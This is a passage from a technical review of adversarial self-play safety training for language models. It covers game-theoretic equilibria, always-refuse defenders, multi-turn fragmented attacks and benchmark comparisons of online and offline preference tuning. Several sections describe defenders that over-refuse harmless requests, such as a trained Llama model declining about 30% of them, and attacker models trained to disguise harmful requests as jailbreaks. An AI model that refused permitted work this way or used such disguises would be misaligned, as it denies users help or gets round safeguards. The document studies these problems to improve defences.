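The guarantee also covers only the attackers that the game allows. In training, both roles earn extra reward for writing in a set format, and the attacker earns a further reward for keeping harmless requests harmless when it rewrites them. Liu and colleagues interpret these rewards as approximate limits on the permitted attackers and defenders, and they place defenders that refuse harmless requests outside those limits. That rules out the refuse-everything defender their proof relies on. The proof then needs a different fallback, a defender that is safe on every harmful prompt and still answers the harmless ones. Whether a particular model can become such a defender is an empirical question.

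Liu and colleagues conclude that both sides must keep adapting, because fixing either one removes the guarantee. A fixed attacker does not test the defender's answers to prompts it never sends. But the theorem describes a finished defender, regardless of how developers produced it, so a model that answered every prompt safely after offline tuning would be just as hard to attack. The theorem is therefore a better argument for testing a model against an adaptive attacker than for training it against one.

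### A best response to every prompt

Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. For such a defender, Theorem 1 limits only the average score. Suppose a prompt gets a helpful, safe answer worth 0.5 nine times in ten and an unsafe answer worth −1 one time in ten. The average is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. If the attacker can already hold the defender's average to 0 with other prompts, it gains nothing by sending this one, so the occasional unsafe answer can persist at equilibrium.

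Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, close this gap by taking the order of moves into account. The defender reads the prompt before it answers, so each prompt opens a small game of its own, or subgame. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires a best response in every subgame, including those the attacker never opens:

$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid y_A)\ \in\ \arg\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_D(y_A,y_D)\,\big]\quad\text{for every prompt } y_A$$

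Here $r_D$ is the defender's reward. The attacker must choose the prompts that maximize its own reward against this defender. The defender in the example fails the test because it could raise its average on that prompt from 0.35 to 0.5 by dropping the unsafe answer. A best response gives positive probability only to answers with the highest available score. A refusal or some other safe fallback scores at least 0, so every answer a best-responding defender might give also scores at least 0, which extends the guarantee from the average to each sampled answer.

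The proof uses only the defender's half of the definition, so it would hold whatever the attacker's reward was. It works because a defender that always gives the best-scoring answer never gives one that scores worse than a refusal. The attacker matters in practice because no training run can optimise the answer to every possible prompt, and an attacker can find prompts where the current answers fall short. Wen and colleagues say that finding an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. They approximate it with two separate models, training each in turn against a frozen copy of the other and switching every 15 steps.

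### The defender that refuses everything

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) object in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that an equilibrium can be safe but useless. A defender that refuses every prompt scores 0 against any attacker, so the attacker cannot lower its score by changing prompts. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer can score above 0, the defender cannot gain by changing its answers either, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. An "oracle" defender gives the best possible answer to every prompt, and the attacker's best strategy against it is also to send only prompts where the top score is 0. Both equilibria score 0 and can have the same attacker, so the training signal does not distinguish between them.

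The table gives the defender's score under two scoring rules in a game with one harmful and one harmless prompt. In the simple rule, an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal 0, and a helpful answer to the harmless prompt 1. The graded rule uses the values from Wen and colleagues' training. A safe response scores 1 and an unsafe one −1, with 0.5 added if the defender was right to answer or refuse and 0.5 subtracted if it was wrong.

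| Defender | Simple rule, harmful prompt | Simple rule, harmless prompt | Graded rule, harmful prompt | Graded rule, harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Discriminates | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Always refusing and discriminating score the same on the harmful prompt under either rule. They score differently on the harmless prompt, but under the simple rule this matters only if the attacker has to send it. Let $p$ be the share of harmless prompts. Always complying then averages $2p-1$, always refusing 0, and discriminating $p$. Discriminating scores highest whenever $p$ is above zero, but its margin over always refusing is only 0.01 if one prompt in a hundred is harmless. An attacker that can choose $p$ does best against a discriminating defender by setting it to zero, which removes the difference between discriminating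 and always refusing.

Under the graded rule, a defender that always refuses scores 1.5 on harmful prompts but only 0.5 on harmless ones, so the attacker gains by sending harmless prompts. The defender can then gain one point by answering them, so always refusing is no longer an equilibrium.

Self-RedTeam's training includes both safeguards. It gives the attacker equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests to rewrite, and it rewards the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless one. The always-refuse equilibrium is therefore more of a problem for the idealised game in Theorem 1 than for the trained system. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, models trained with Self-RedTeam still complied with 89% to 97% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, about two to three percentage points lower than before training.

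Tan and colleagues' reward ranks a safe and helpful answer above a bare refusal. If some dangerous requests allow such an answer, the reward could distinguish between the two defenders even without harmless prompts.

*GPT-Red* rewards defenders both for resisting the attack and for completing their original task. A defender that resists by abandoning its task loses reward even though the attack failed, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Theorem 1 therefore does not apply, because its proof requires the attacker to gain whatever the defender loses. The subgame perfect version still holds, provided that an unsafe answer can never score higher than a refusal, however useful it is.

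### Harm spread over several requests

The same problem arises in conversations with several turns. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen et al., 2026) studies attackers that split a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The defender scores −1 if the conversation as a whole causes harm and 0 otherwise, and the game counts only conversations with a harmful goal. The paper assumes that a conversation cannot cause harm if the defender refuses every request. Always refusing therefore scores 0, the maximum, whatever the attacker does, so it is part of an equilibrium (Proposition 6.1). Unlike the single-prompt argument, this one needs no special condition on the attacker. Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques worked on both this paper and Self-RedTeam, so the objection is no longer much in dispute.

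They propose changing the objective. Developers would consider only defenders that never fail on a harmful conversation, and choose the one that is most helpful in the harmless conversation where it does worst.

The same request can complete a harmful plan in one conversation and belong to ordinary work in another. A defender that sees only the latest request has to treat both alike, so it can rule out failure only by refusing both. A longer window does not always solve this, because the deciding request may have come before it. *Reflections and Fragments* shows that a running record of the facts relevant to safety can solve the problem under certain conditions. With $m$ relevant fragments, the record may have to distinguish $2^m$ combinations, but storing which fragments have appeared takes only $m$ bits.

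An imperfect record can still be useful. If it wrongly marks a dangerous moment as safe at most 1% of the time, the paper's bound on the failure rate over ten turns is 10%. But an attacker can aim for the rare cases the record misses, so the 1% has to hold in the worst case, not just in typical conversations.

### One model in both roles

*The Attacker in the Mirror* also criticises the use of one model as both attacker and defender. If both roles share the weights $\theta$, the average update is proportional to

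$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(y_A,y_D)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)\;-\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big]$$

Each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make a text more likely. When the defender earns a positive score, the update makes its answer more likely and the attack prompt less likely. When an attack succeeds, the score is negative and both effects reverse. Two separate models would receive the same signals, but each would adjust only its own weights. In a shared model, an update that improves one role also changes the other. The paper argues that the shared model therefore drifts towards agreement between its attacks and answers, and the attacker stops producing prompts that seriously challenge the defender.

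The formula shows that the roles can interfere, but not that training must stagnate. Whether it does depends on how much the two updates conflict, which varies with the model and the data. The derivation also omits the instructions that assign the role. The same weights can produce very different behaviour under different instructions, so a large enough model might learn both strategies. Liu and colleagues rescale the training signal separately for each role, and report that this was critical for learning from opposite rewards.

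The proposed remedy freezes the original model and trains a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for each role. On 100 harmful requests, attackers trained this way succeeded against the original 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 35% of the time, compared with 18% for Self-RedTeam's attacker. Against the 7-billion-parameter model, they succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 9%. This is reasonable evidence that sharing weights weakens the attacker at these model sizes.

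The evidence on defenders is more mixed. The smallest defender did better with separate adapters than with Self-RedTeam on all five sets of attacks for which the paper gives success rates, but at 14 billion parameters Self-RedTeam did better on four of the five. Larger models may keep the two roles separate more easily, but we can't tell from this comparison, because training with adapters also updates far fewer weights than Self-RedTeam does.

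Self-agreement would make a loop level off too early, and this might not be visible in the training record. Liu and colleagues report that their defender's rate of harmless answers settles near 100%, and they take this as a sign that training is approaching the safe region their theorem describes. But the rate could also settle there because the attacker has stopped improving.

### What reaching equilibrium would mean

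A loop that reached a safe and useful equilibrium would stop improving because no prompt available to the attacker would produce an answer that the judge scored as unsafe. If the held-out attacks were among those prompts and the judge scored the answers correctly, the loop's failure rate would be zero, and its lead over offline tuning could not grow further.

Liu and colleagues state that Theorem 1 does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Training each side against the latest version of the other can cycle without settling. Suppose that a defender has to stay useful and can guard against only one of two disguises at a time. The attacker switches to the unguarded disguise, the defender retrains and loses its old protection, and the attacker switches back. The only equilibrium is for each side to choose between the two disguises at random with equal odds, and half of all attacks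 then succeed. This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the defender has no fallback that is both safe and allowed. But a loop can still reach an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, while the model is unsafe.

Fictitious play can break such a cycle by having each side respond to the whole history of its opponent's strategies. In the example, this would move the average behaviour of both sides towards the even mix. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) uses fictitious play with a population of attackers and defenders, and claims guaranteed convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Such guarantees generally require each side to find a near-best response at every step, which is hard to verify when the attacker can write practically any text.

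*Reflections and Fragments* leaves convergence guarantees for multi-turn conversations to future work. None of these theorems gives the number of rounds a language model would need, so they are compatible with a lead that grows for fifty rounds or one that disappears after three.

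## Experiments on general tasks: online against offline training

Theory doesn't settle how large the online advantage is or how long it lasts, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The best-controlled experiments cover summaries, conversation, mathematics and general instructions, and few address safety. They isolate the effect of training on fresh answers, generated by the model during training, but provide much less evidence about whether that effect builds up over many rounds.

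### The same loss with two sources of answers

Tang and colleagues used four public sets of preference pairs. One contains summaries, two contain Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and one comes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large model supplied the ground truth. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels, then used it to relabel the training pairs.

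The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a second preference model of that size learned from the same pairs and then ranked new answers from the model in training. Both kinds of run minimised the IPO loss (identity preference optimisation), a close relative of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

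Here $h$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the two log-ratios move apart, whereas the IPO loss reaches zero at a set distance (5 when β is 0.1) and rises beyond it.

Tang and colleagues measured each model's win rate against a strong fixed opponent and plotted it against KL divergence from the starting model. The win rate rose and then fell in both online and offline training, the usual sign of overoptimisation. At equal KL divergence, the online model generally won more often, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap between the best win rates was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

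Tang and colleagues gave the offline method a fair chance by trying three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths for it, while keeping a single configuration for the online runs. Offline results depend heavily on such settings. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) tuned Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium model on safety and helpfulness data with DPO and two offline variants. The three methods scored about the same at their best settings, but DPO's score fell sharply between its best setting and its 75th-percentile one, and many DPO runs never improved on the starting model. An experimenter who tunes the online method carefully and the offline one casually can therefore produce a large gap through tuning alone.

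Harmlessness is the closest of the four tasks to safety training, and Tang and colleagues noticed that models needed fewer steps to learn it. Online training's lead was smaller on this task, as the generation–verification argument would predict if most good answers were refusals, but nobody tested that explanation. The win rate also differs from an attack success rate, because a model could win more comparisons by refusing more gracefully than its opponent without any change in how often attacks work.

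### Replaying the online data in a different order

If online training works only because its data cover more kinds of answers, offline training on the data saved from an online run should work equally well. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every batch from their online runs. Replaying the batches in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, because the same starting model received the same data in the same order. They then shuffled the batches, so that the prompts, answers and labels were unchanged but an answer from the end of the run could appear at the beginning.

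On most of the datasets, training on the shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline training. The probable exception was Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online performance. Tang and colleagues also varied the amount of shuffling and found that performance fell only when the shuffling was substantial.

The usefulness of a preference pair seems to depend on whether it suits the model at that point in training. An early model would hardly ever write the answers produced late in the loop, so learning which of two such answers is better may do little to change what it does write. A developer who trains a model on downloaded answers from someone else's finished safety loop may therefore gain less from them than the model trained in that loop did.

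Two further results weaken this conclusion. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a best-of-2 loss, which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair and ignores the worse one. With that loss, training on shuffled data matched the online run. When they scaled the model from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, training on shuffled data also recovered much more of the online performance on two of the three tasks in that test. Sensitivity to data order may therefore come partly from small model size and partly from losses that lower the probability of rejected answers. In either case, the online run is still needed to generate the data that is later shuffled.

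Offline training still fell short of online training when it used better answers. Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs of answers from a fully trained online model with a high win rate and labeled them with the ground-truth judge. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model.

Online training also outperformed ordinary offline training with most losses and model sizes. With the best-of-2 loss, it kept its advantage on two of three datasets but lost it on the third, Chatbot Arena. The advantage shrank slowly as models got larger, and Tang and colleagues could not tell whether it would keep shrinking.

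Their oddest finding is that online models wrote better answers than offline models but were worse at judging the fixed pairs. Offline models identified the preferred answer in 60% to 70% of those pairs, while online models did no better than chance. Offline training also made the preferred answers less likely than before, and the rejected ones even less likely. The lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset, as in Song and colleagues' three-answer example.

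### How often the data need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how out of date the training data can become, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For math problems, a program checked each final answer against a reference solution, and each training pair consisted of a correct answer and a wrong one. For open instructions, they took requests from real ChatGPT conversations and used a reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers.

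The experiments also included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to one prompt and rewards each answer by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If two of eight answers to a math problem are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

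The table shows the share of problems solved on Math500 and NuminaMath, and scores on open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o. Higher is better on all four benchmarks.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
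| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Occasional refreshing preserves most of the gain from online training. On NuminaMath, online DPO leads offline DPO by 3.2 points, and refreshing every 100 steps keeps 2.9 points (91%) of that lead. On AlpacaEval, refreshing every 10 steps keeps 93% of a much larger lead. The same model keeps only 39% of the lead on Arena-Hard, but 97% when an older version of GPT-4 is the judge, so the shortfall depends at least as much on the judge as on stale data.

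On open instructions, however, Lanchantin and colleagues found a refresh every 100 steps too unstable to use. They had 1,000 prompts and trained on 32 at a time, so the model would have seen every prompt about three times between refreshes. A safety loop that trains once on 1,000 new pairs in batches of 32 takes about 31 steps per round, which is longer than the intervals that worked for instructions but shorter than the 100 steps that failed.

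Despite these gains, the model trained online on instructions alone got worse at mathematics, with its Math500 score falling from 47.4% to 35.0%. Answers to open instructions tended to get longer, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. To counter this, Lanchantin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted score. AlpacaEval's win rate also corrects for length.

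More recent comparisons have mixed results on how stale training data can be before it harms the model. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason more briefly by imitating selected answers it generated. In its experiments, constant resampling shortened the reasoning and preserved accuracy. A variant with seven iterations, each using data held fixed for a full pass, shortened the reasoning only modestly and substantially reduced accuracy.

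*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a robotics study, comes closer to a matched budget. It held the amount of data and the number of training steps constant and changed only how data collection and training alternated. Many short iterations worked better than one long collection phase followed by one long training phase. More data helped, with diminishing returns, but more training on the same data sometimes hurt performance. Robotics is a distant analogy for safety training, but few language-model studies control both data and training steps this well.

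### Whether a different loss can replace fresh data

The main challenge to these results comes from Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions, and the online versions of DPO and two other methods had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. The gap disappeared when they kept the offline data but made two changes to the training procedure. They updated the reference model at regular intervals, and they limited how much each token's log-ratio could count, with different limits for increases and decreases. On mathematics, the same changes let GRPO perform equally well when data was sampled up to 64 times less often.

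Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh explain this through prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, but the result would stand without that explanation. They say their method closes the gap if the starting model already gives the offline answers a high enough average probability, and they expressly don't claim that it does so for every offline dataset. This agrees with Tang and colleagues, whose offline runs also did best on answers close to the starting model's own.

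Updating the reference model may matter considerably on its own. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), DPO with on-policy data and a frozen reference scored 50. Refreshing the reference every 2,000 steps raised the score to 68, and every 200 steps to 73. The cause is the weight DPO gives each pair in its update. With β at 0.1, a pair whose log-ratios are 30 apart has a weight of σ(−3), or about 0.05, so the model learns almost nothing from it. A new reference resets the difference to zero and the weight to 0.5. A safety loop that never updates its reference could therefore level off even while its attacker is still finding failures.

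In the mathematics runs above, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model in online and semi-online DPO but kept it frozen in offline DPO, so some of the apparent benefit of fresh data may come from the updated reference. That can't account for the whole online advantage, because in the instruction runs the reference stayed frozen in every version of DPO and the online lead was larger.

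Other work from 2026 supports the view that it matters which model wrote the answers in the preference pairs. *CroCo* (2026) compares DPO on a 9-billion-parameter model's own answers with DPO on answers from aya-3B, a smaller model. Training on aya-3B's answers improved on the baseline by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all, well short of the gain from the model's own answers. *OffSeeker* (2026) argues for offline DPO as a cheaper substitute for online reinforcement learning in research agents, which search for information over many steps. Its roughly 21,000 pairs come from the model about to be trained, so they start out on-policy.

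A fair offline baseline for a safety loop should use answers sampled from the loop's starting model. Saha and colleagues instead compared their loop with training on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs, which is a weaker baseline if those pairs contain answers the model would rarely give. Some of their loop's advantage may come from training on the model's own answers, which a developer can do once without a loop.

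### Iterated DPO in 2024

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made one of the early comparisons of offline DPO, iterated DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO, which trains against a separate reward model, was then the standard online method. One of their tests used SafeRLHF, a collection of questions whose paired answers carry separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They trained Llama-2-7B on it and scored the results with evaluation models from the dataset's makers. Helpfulness below is relative to the makers' own model, and higher is better.

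| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Offline DPO after imitating safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Best offline DPO after filtering pairs | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterated DPO, round 3 | 99.9% | −3.26 |
| Iterated DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

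The iterated method's lead depends almost entirely on which offline run it is compared with. After four rounds it leads the simplest offline run by 44.5 points and the best one, which dropped pairs whose two answers had the same safety label, by 4.1. The iterated method gained 13 points from the first round to the second, 0.2 from the second to the third, and nothing in the fourth. By then almost no unsafe answers remained on these questions, so the percentage of safe answers had little room to rise. A separate harmfulness score improved in all four rounds, which may mean that the answers were still getting safer or that the model was getting better at producing answers the scorer rates well.

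These rounds also don't isolate the effect of fresh data, because in each one Xu and colleagues sampled new answers, labelled them with a learned reward model and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model. PPO was about as safe as this iterative training and much more helpful, so comparing safety rates alone would miss a large difference in helpfulness.

Iterated DPO made the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model worse at programming. The model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in one benchmark before preference training, 34.2% after iterated DPO and 44.4% after PPO. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that online DPO matched GRPO on mathematics. One difference is that Xu and colleagues often got no correct answer from the model and used a solution from the dataset as the preferred one, while Lanchantin and colleagues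 skipped such problems. The early iterated runs may therefore have been less on-policy than they appear.

### One training run on fixed prompts

Apart from the four rounds in Xu and colleagues' safety test, these language-model studies measure the gap between the methods after one training run. A 20-point lead after one run is compatible with any of the three patterns for the gap. Lanchantin and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint of each run, so their scores would not show a later decline. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* predicts that the two approaches differ exponentially in how much data they need, but testing that would take a series of runs at increasing budgets.

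The prompts are the greater obstacle to applying these results to safety. All the language-model experiments above take their prompts from fixed collections. Some of those prompts were hostile, because Anthropic gathered its harmlessness dialogues by asking people to provoke harmful answers, but no attacker adapted prompts to the model in training. Tang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from the training set, since they weren't studying generalisation. A win rate is an average over such prompts, so rare failures hardly affect it. If a model answers one prompt in 1,000 unsafely, someone who sends 1,000 prompts at random has a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer, and an attacker who learns from each attempt would need far fewer prompts.

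*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes online preference tuning as mostly reshaping what a model already does, because the training data contain only what the model produces. In safety training, an attacker changes what the model produces by finding prompts that draw out rarer behaviour. This could make a loop's advantage larger than these experiments suggest, as long as the attacker keeps finding new kinds of failure. It also makes the judge's task harder, because the judge has to score answers to prompts unlike any it learned from. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the online model moved away from the original data, even though no one was searching for the preference model's mistakes.

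## Experiments on safety: adaptive loops against fixed data

In four studies from 2026, an attacker keeps writing new prompts during safety training. Only one of them compares its loop with strictly offline preference tuning, which uses answer pairs collected in advance. The baselines in the other three use fixed prompts or a frozen attacker, but their defenders still learn from their own fresh answers. Comparisons with those baselines can therefore measure the effect of changing attacks but not of fresh answers.

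### Self-generated pairs against 70,000 human-labelled ones

Self-MOA, a loop built by Saha and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test. They compared it with a single run of the same DPO variant on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs from the public PKU-RLHF dataset. Both methods started from the same four small models, which had lost their safety training through fine-tuning on 15,582 harmful questions and answers.

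On six sets of hostile requests, 718 in all, the loop's models were 17.1% safer on average than the offline ones. On SALAD-Bench, a benchmark with more than 21,000 questions, they were 12.3% safer. These percentages compare average harmfulness scores, so they don't measure how many attacks stopped working. A model that played no part in training gave the scores, so it is less likely that the loop's models had merely learned to score well with the judge used in training.

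The loop's models were 6.75% less helpful than the offline models on the hostile requests, 7.5% more helpful on SALAD-Bench and 0.7% more helpful on harmless requests. The loss on hostile requests is hard to interpret, because a model can score high on helpfulness by complying with a dangerous request.

Much of the difference comes from one model, Gemma-2, where the loop's version was 36.3% safer than the offline version but 27.2% less helpful. If the published averages are plain means over the four models, the loop's versions of the other three were about 10.7% safer on average, with almost no difference in helpfulness.

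The manual ratings depend on Gemma-2 even more. Four experienced annotators rated the safety of each model's answers to 30 prompts, with one annotator per item. Higher scores mean safer answers.

| Training | Gemma-2 | Gemma-3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety removed | 2.10 | 2.97 | 2.43 | 2.77 | 2.57 |
| Offline, human-labelled pairs | 2.13 | 3.67 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 3.24 |
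| Loop | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.83 | 3.67 | 3.50 |

Saha and colleagues report that the loop's average is 7.9% higher than offline tuning's. Without Gemma-2, the averages are 3.60 for the loop and 3.61 for offline tuning. Offline tuning raised the other three models by 0.7 to 1.0 points but Gemma-2 by only 0.03. The Gemma-2 result looks more like a training run that went wrong than a limit of fixed data, although nobody has rerun it with other settings. With 30 prompts per model, some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

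Saha and colleagues plot the safety score after every retraining stage. They describe the trend as consistent, with minor fluctuations, and do not name a stage at which any model levels off. The loop ended after 15 search rounds whether or not a model was still improving, so a curve that was still rising at the end would not show how much higher the score could go. The number of stages varied from five for Qwen to eight for Gemma-2, because a stage begins only when the search has produced 1,000 pairs whose answers differ enough in score. A model whose answers have become uniformly safe should therefore take longer to reach its next stage, so the number of rounds per stage would be a useful sign of a plateau.

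Even if we accept the lead, we can't tell what caused it, because the loop and the offline run differ in their prompts, answers, label source and number of pairs. Saha and colleagues also warn, based on early experiments, that results may differ for models that already have safety training, which are the kind developers usually work with.

Liu and colleagues ran Self-RedTeam, their self-play method, on Llama-3.1-8B with and without its original safety training, which gives a rough idea of how much the starting point matters. Attack success on disguised harmful requests fell by 46 percentage points in the model with safety training and by 75 points in the one without it. The model without safety training also became less willing to answer disguised harmless requests, answering 19 points fewer, compared with 5 points fewer for the other model.

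### Three loops with released models

Researchers have tested three loops, Self-RedTeam, MAGIC (by Wen and colleagues) and AdvGame, mainly on models with their safety training intact. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. In all three loops, an attacker takes plain harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak and rewrites them to disguise them. The loops differ in most other respects.

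| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender | one model | two models | two models |
| Training method | reinforcement learning | online DPO in the main version | GRPO |
| Judge | WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3Guard |
| Length of training | 200 steps | up to 1,000 steps or 48 hours | 200 steps |
| Graphics processors | 4 | 16 | 4 per role |

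MAGIC needs an extra stage before the game begins. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama model often refused to write attacks, so they first trained the attacker on worked examples of 20 strategies for rewriting harmful requests.

The table shows each full method's effect on two models that all three studies used. Attack success is measured on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests, and answers to harmless requests are measured on its disguised harmless ones. AlpacaEval measures general instruction-following. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training.

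| Method and model | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100 → 94.4 | 29.9 → 27.6 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 33.7 → 33.2 |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| AdvGame, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 → 6.4 | 98.8 → 69.9 | 29.9 → 32.8 |
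| MAGIC, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 → 14.7 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 24.2 → 24.1 |

The studies used different judges, which is probably why the same Qwen model starts at 86.4% in one and at about 70% in the others. Changes within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

All three methods cut attack success substantially, mostly with modest side effects. The main exception is AdvGame on Llama, where the defender refused about 30% of disguised harmless requests. Some of its very low attack success must come from refusing requests because they are disguised. MAGIC had a similar but smaller problem with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose AlpacaEval score fell from 38.1 to 31.0 and whose rate of answering plain harmless questions fell from 93.6% to 88.8%.

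These before-and-after figures combine the effect of adaptive attacks with the effect of additional reinforcement learning. Separating them requires the baselines.

### What self-play adds to reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues trained one defender on a fixed set of 26,000 requests and another through self-play, where the attacker rewrote half of those requests. Both were trained with the same reinforcement learning and the same judge. The researchers also trained a variant of each that mixed in 30,000 of the starting model's own answers to harmless prompts, to protect its general ability. The percentages below are attack success rates on WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

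| Model | Start | Fixed prompts | Self-play | Fixed prompts, own answers added | Self-play, own answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 68.1 | 51.0 | 65.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 59.4 | 31.8 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 51.4 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 34.5 | 14.0 | 25.9 | 21.4 |

Without the added answers, reinforcement learning on fixed prompts lowers attack success by 19 to 33 points, and self-play lowers it by another 17 to 28. Self-play therefore accounts for roughly 40% to 50% of the total improvement. But a developer would not want to release either version, because the 14-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score fell from 36.9 to 22.5 with fixed prompts and to 21.0 with self-play.

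Adding the model's own answers brings those scores back to 35.5 and 38.1. It also shrinks self-play's lead over fixed prompts to between 4.5 and 13.3 points of attack success, which is 10% to 36% of the total improvement. So most of the full Self-RedTeam's improvement on this test would have happened without an adaptive attacker.

Self-play's lead also depends on the benchmark. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that real users circulated, the fixed-prompt defenders did 0.2 to 0.9 points better on all four models. On HarmBench's ready-made attacks, self-play was ahead by 1.5 to 2 points on two models and behind by less than a point on the other two. Its lead is clearest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. Liu and colleagues report that self-play improves safety by 17.3% over the fixed-prompt baseline, but this figure is for the 14-billion-parameter model, where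 self-play did relatively well.

Their training curves suggest why fixed prompts fall behind. The fixed-prompt defender quickly reached near-perfect safety on its training requests. After that, almost all its answers earned the same reward, so further training on those requests provided little signal for improvement.

Computation doesn't explain much of the lead. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts, because the attacker has to write its prompts, but the difference in time disappears when both runs include the added answers. On Llama, those runs took 3 hours 32 minutes with self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes with fixed prompts, the closest match in time in any of these studies. Self-play led by 4.5 points on WildJailbreak in that comparison and had no lead on DAN or HarmBench.

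### Disguised prompts and a learning attacker

Self-play changes two things at once, because the defender trains on disguised requests and the attacker that disguises them keeps learning. As Liu and colleagues describe the training data, only runs with an active attacker include rewritten requests, so the fixed-prompt defenders trained on plain ones. A developer could remove part of that disadvantage by having a model disguise the prompts once, before training starts.

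Wen and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in four ways: on plain requests with no attacker, against a frozen attacker that had completed the warm-up, against an attacker that had skipped the warm-up, and with the full method. The last column below is a rough measure of discrimination, the share of disguised harmless requests answered minus the attack success rate on disguised harmful ones. A perfect defender would score 100, and one that ignored harm would score about 0.

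| Training | Attack success | Disguised harmless requests answered | Plain harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 | 29.1 |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 | 78.9 |
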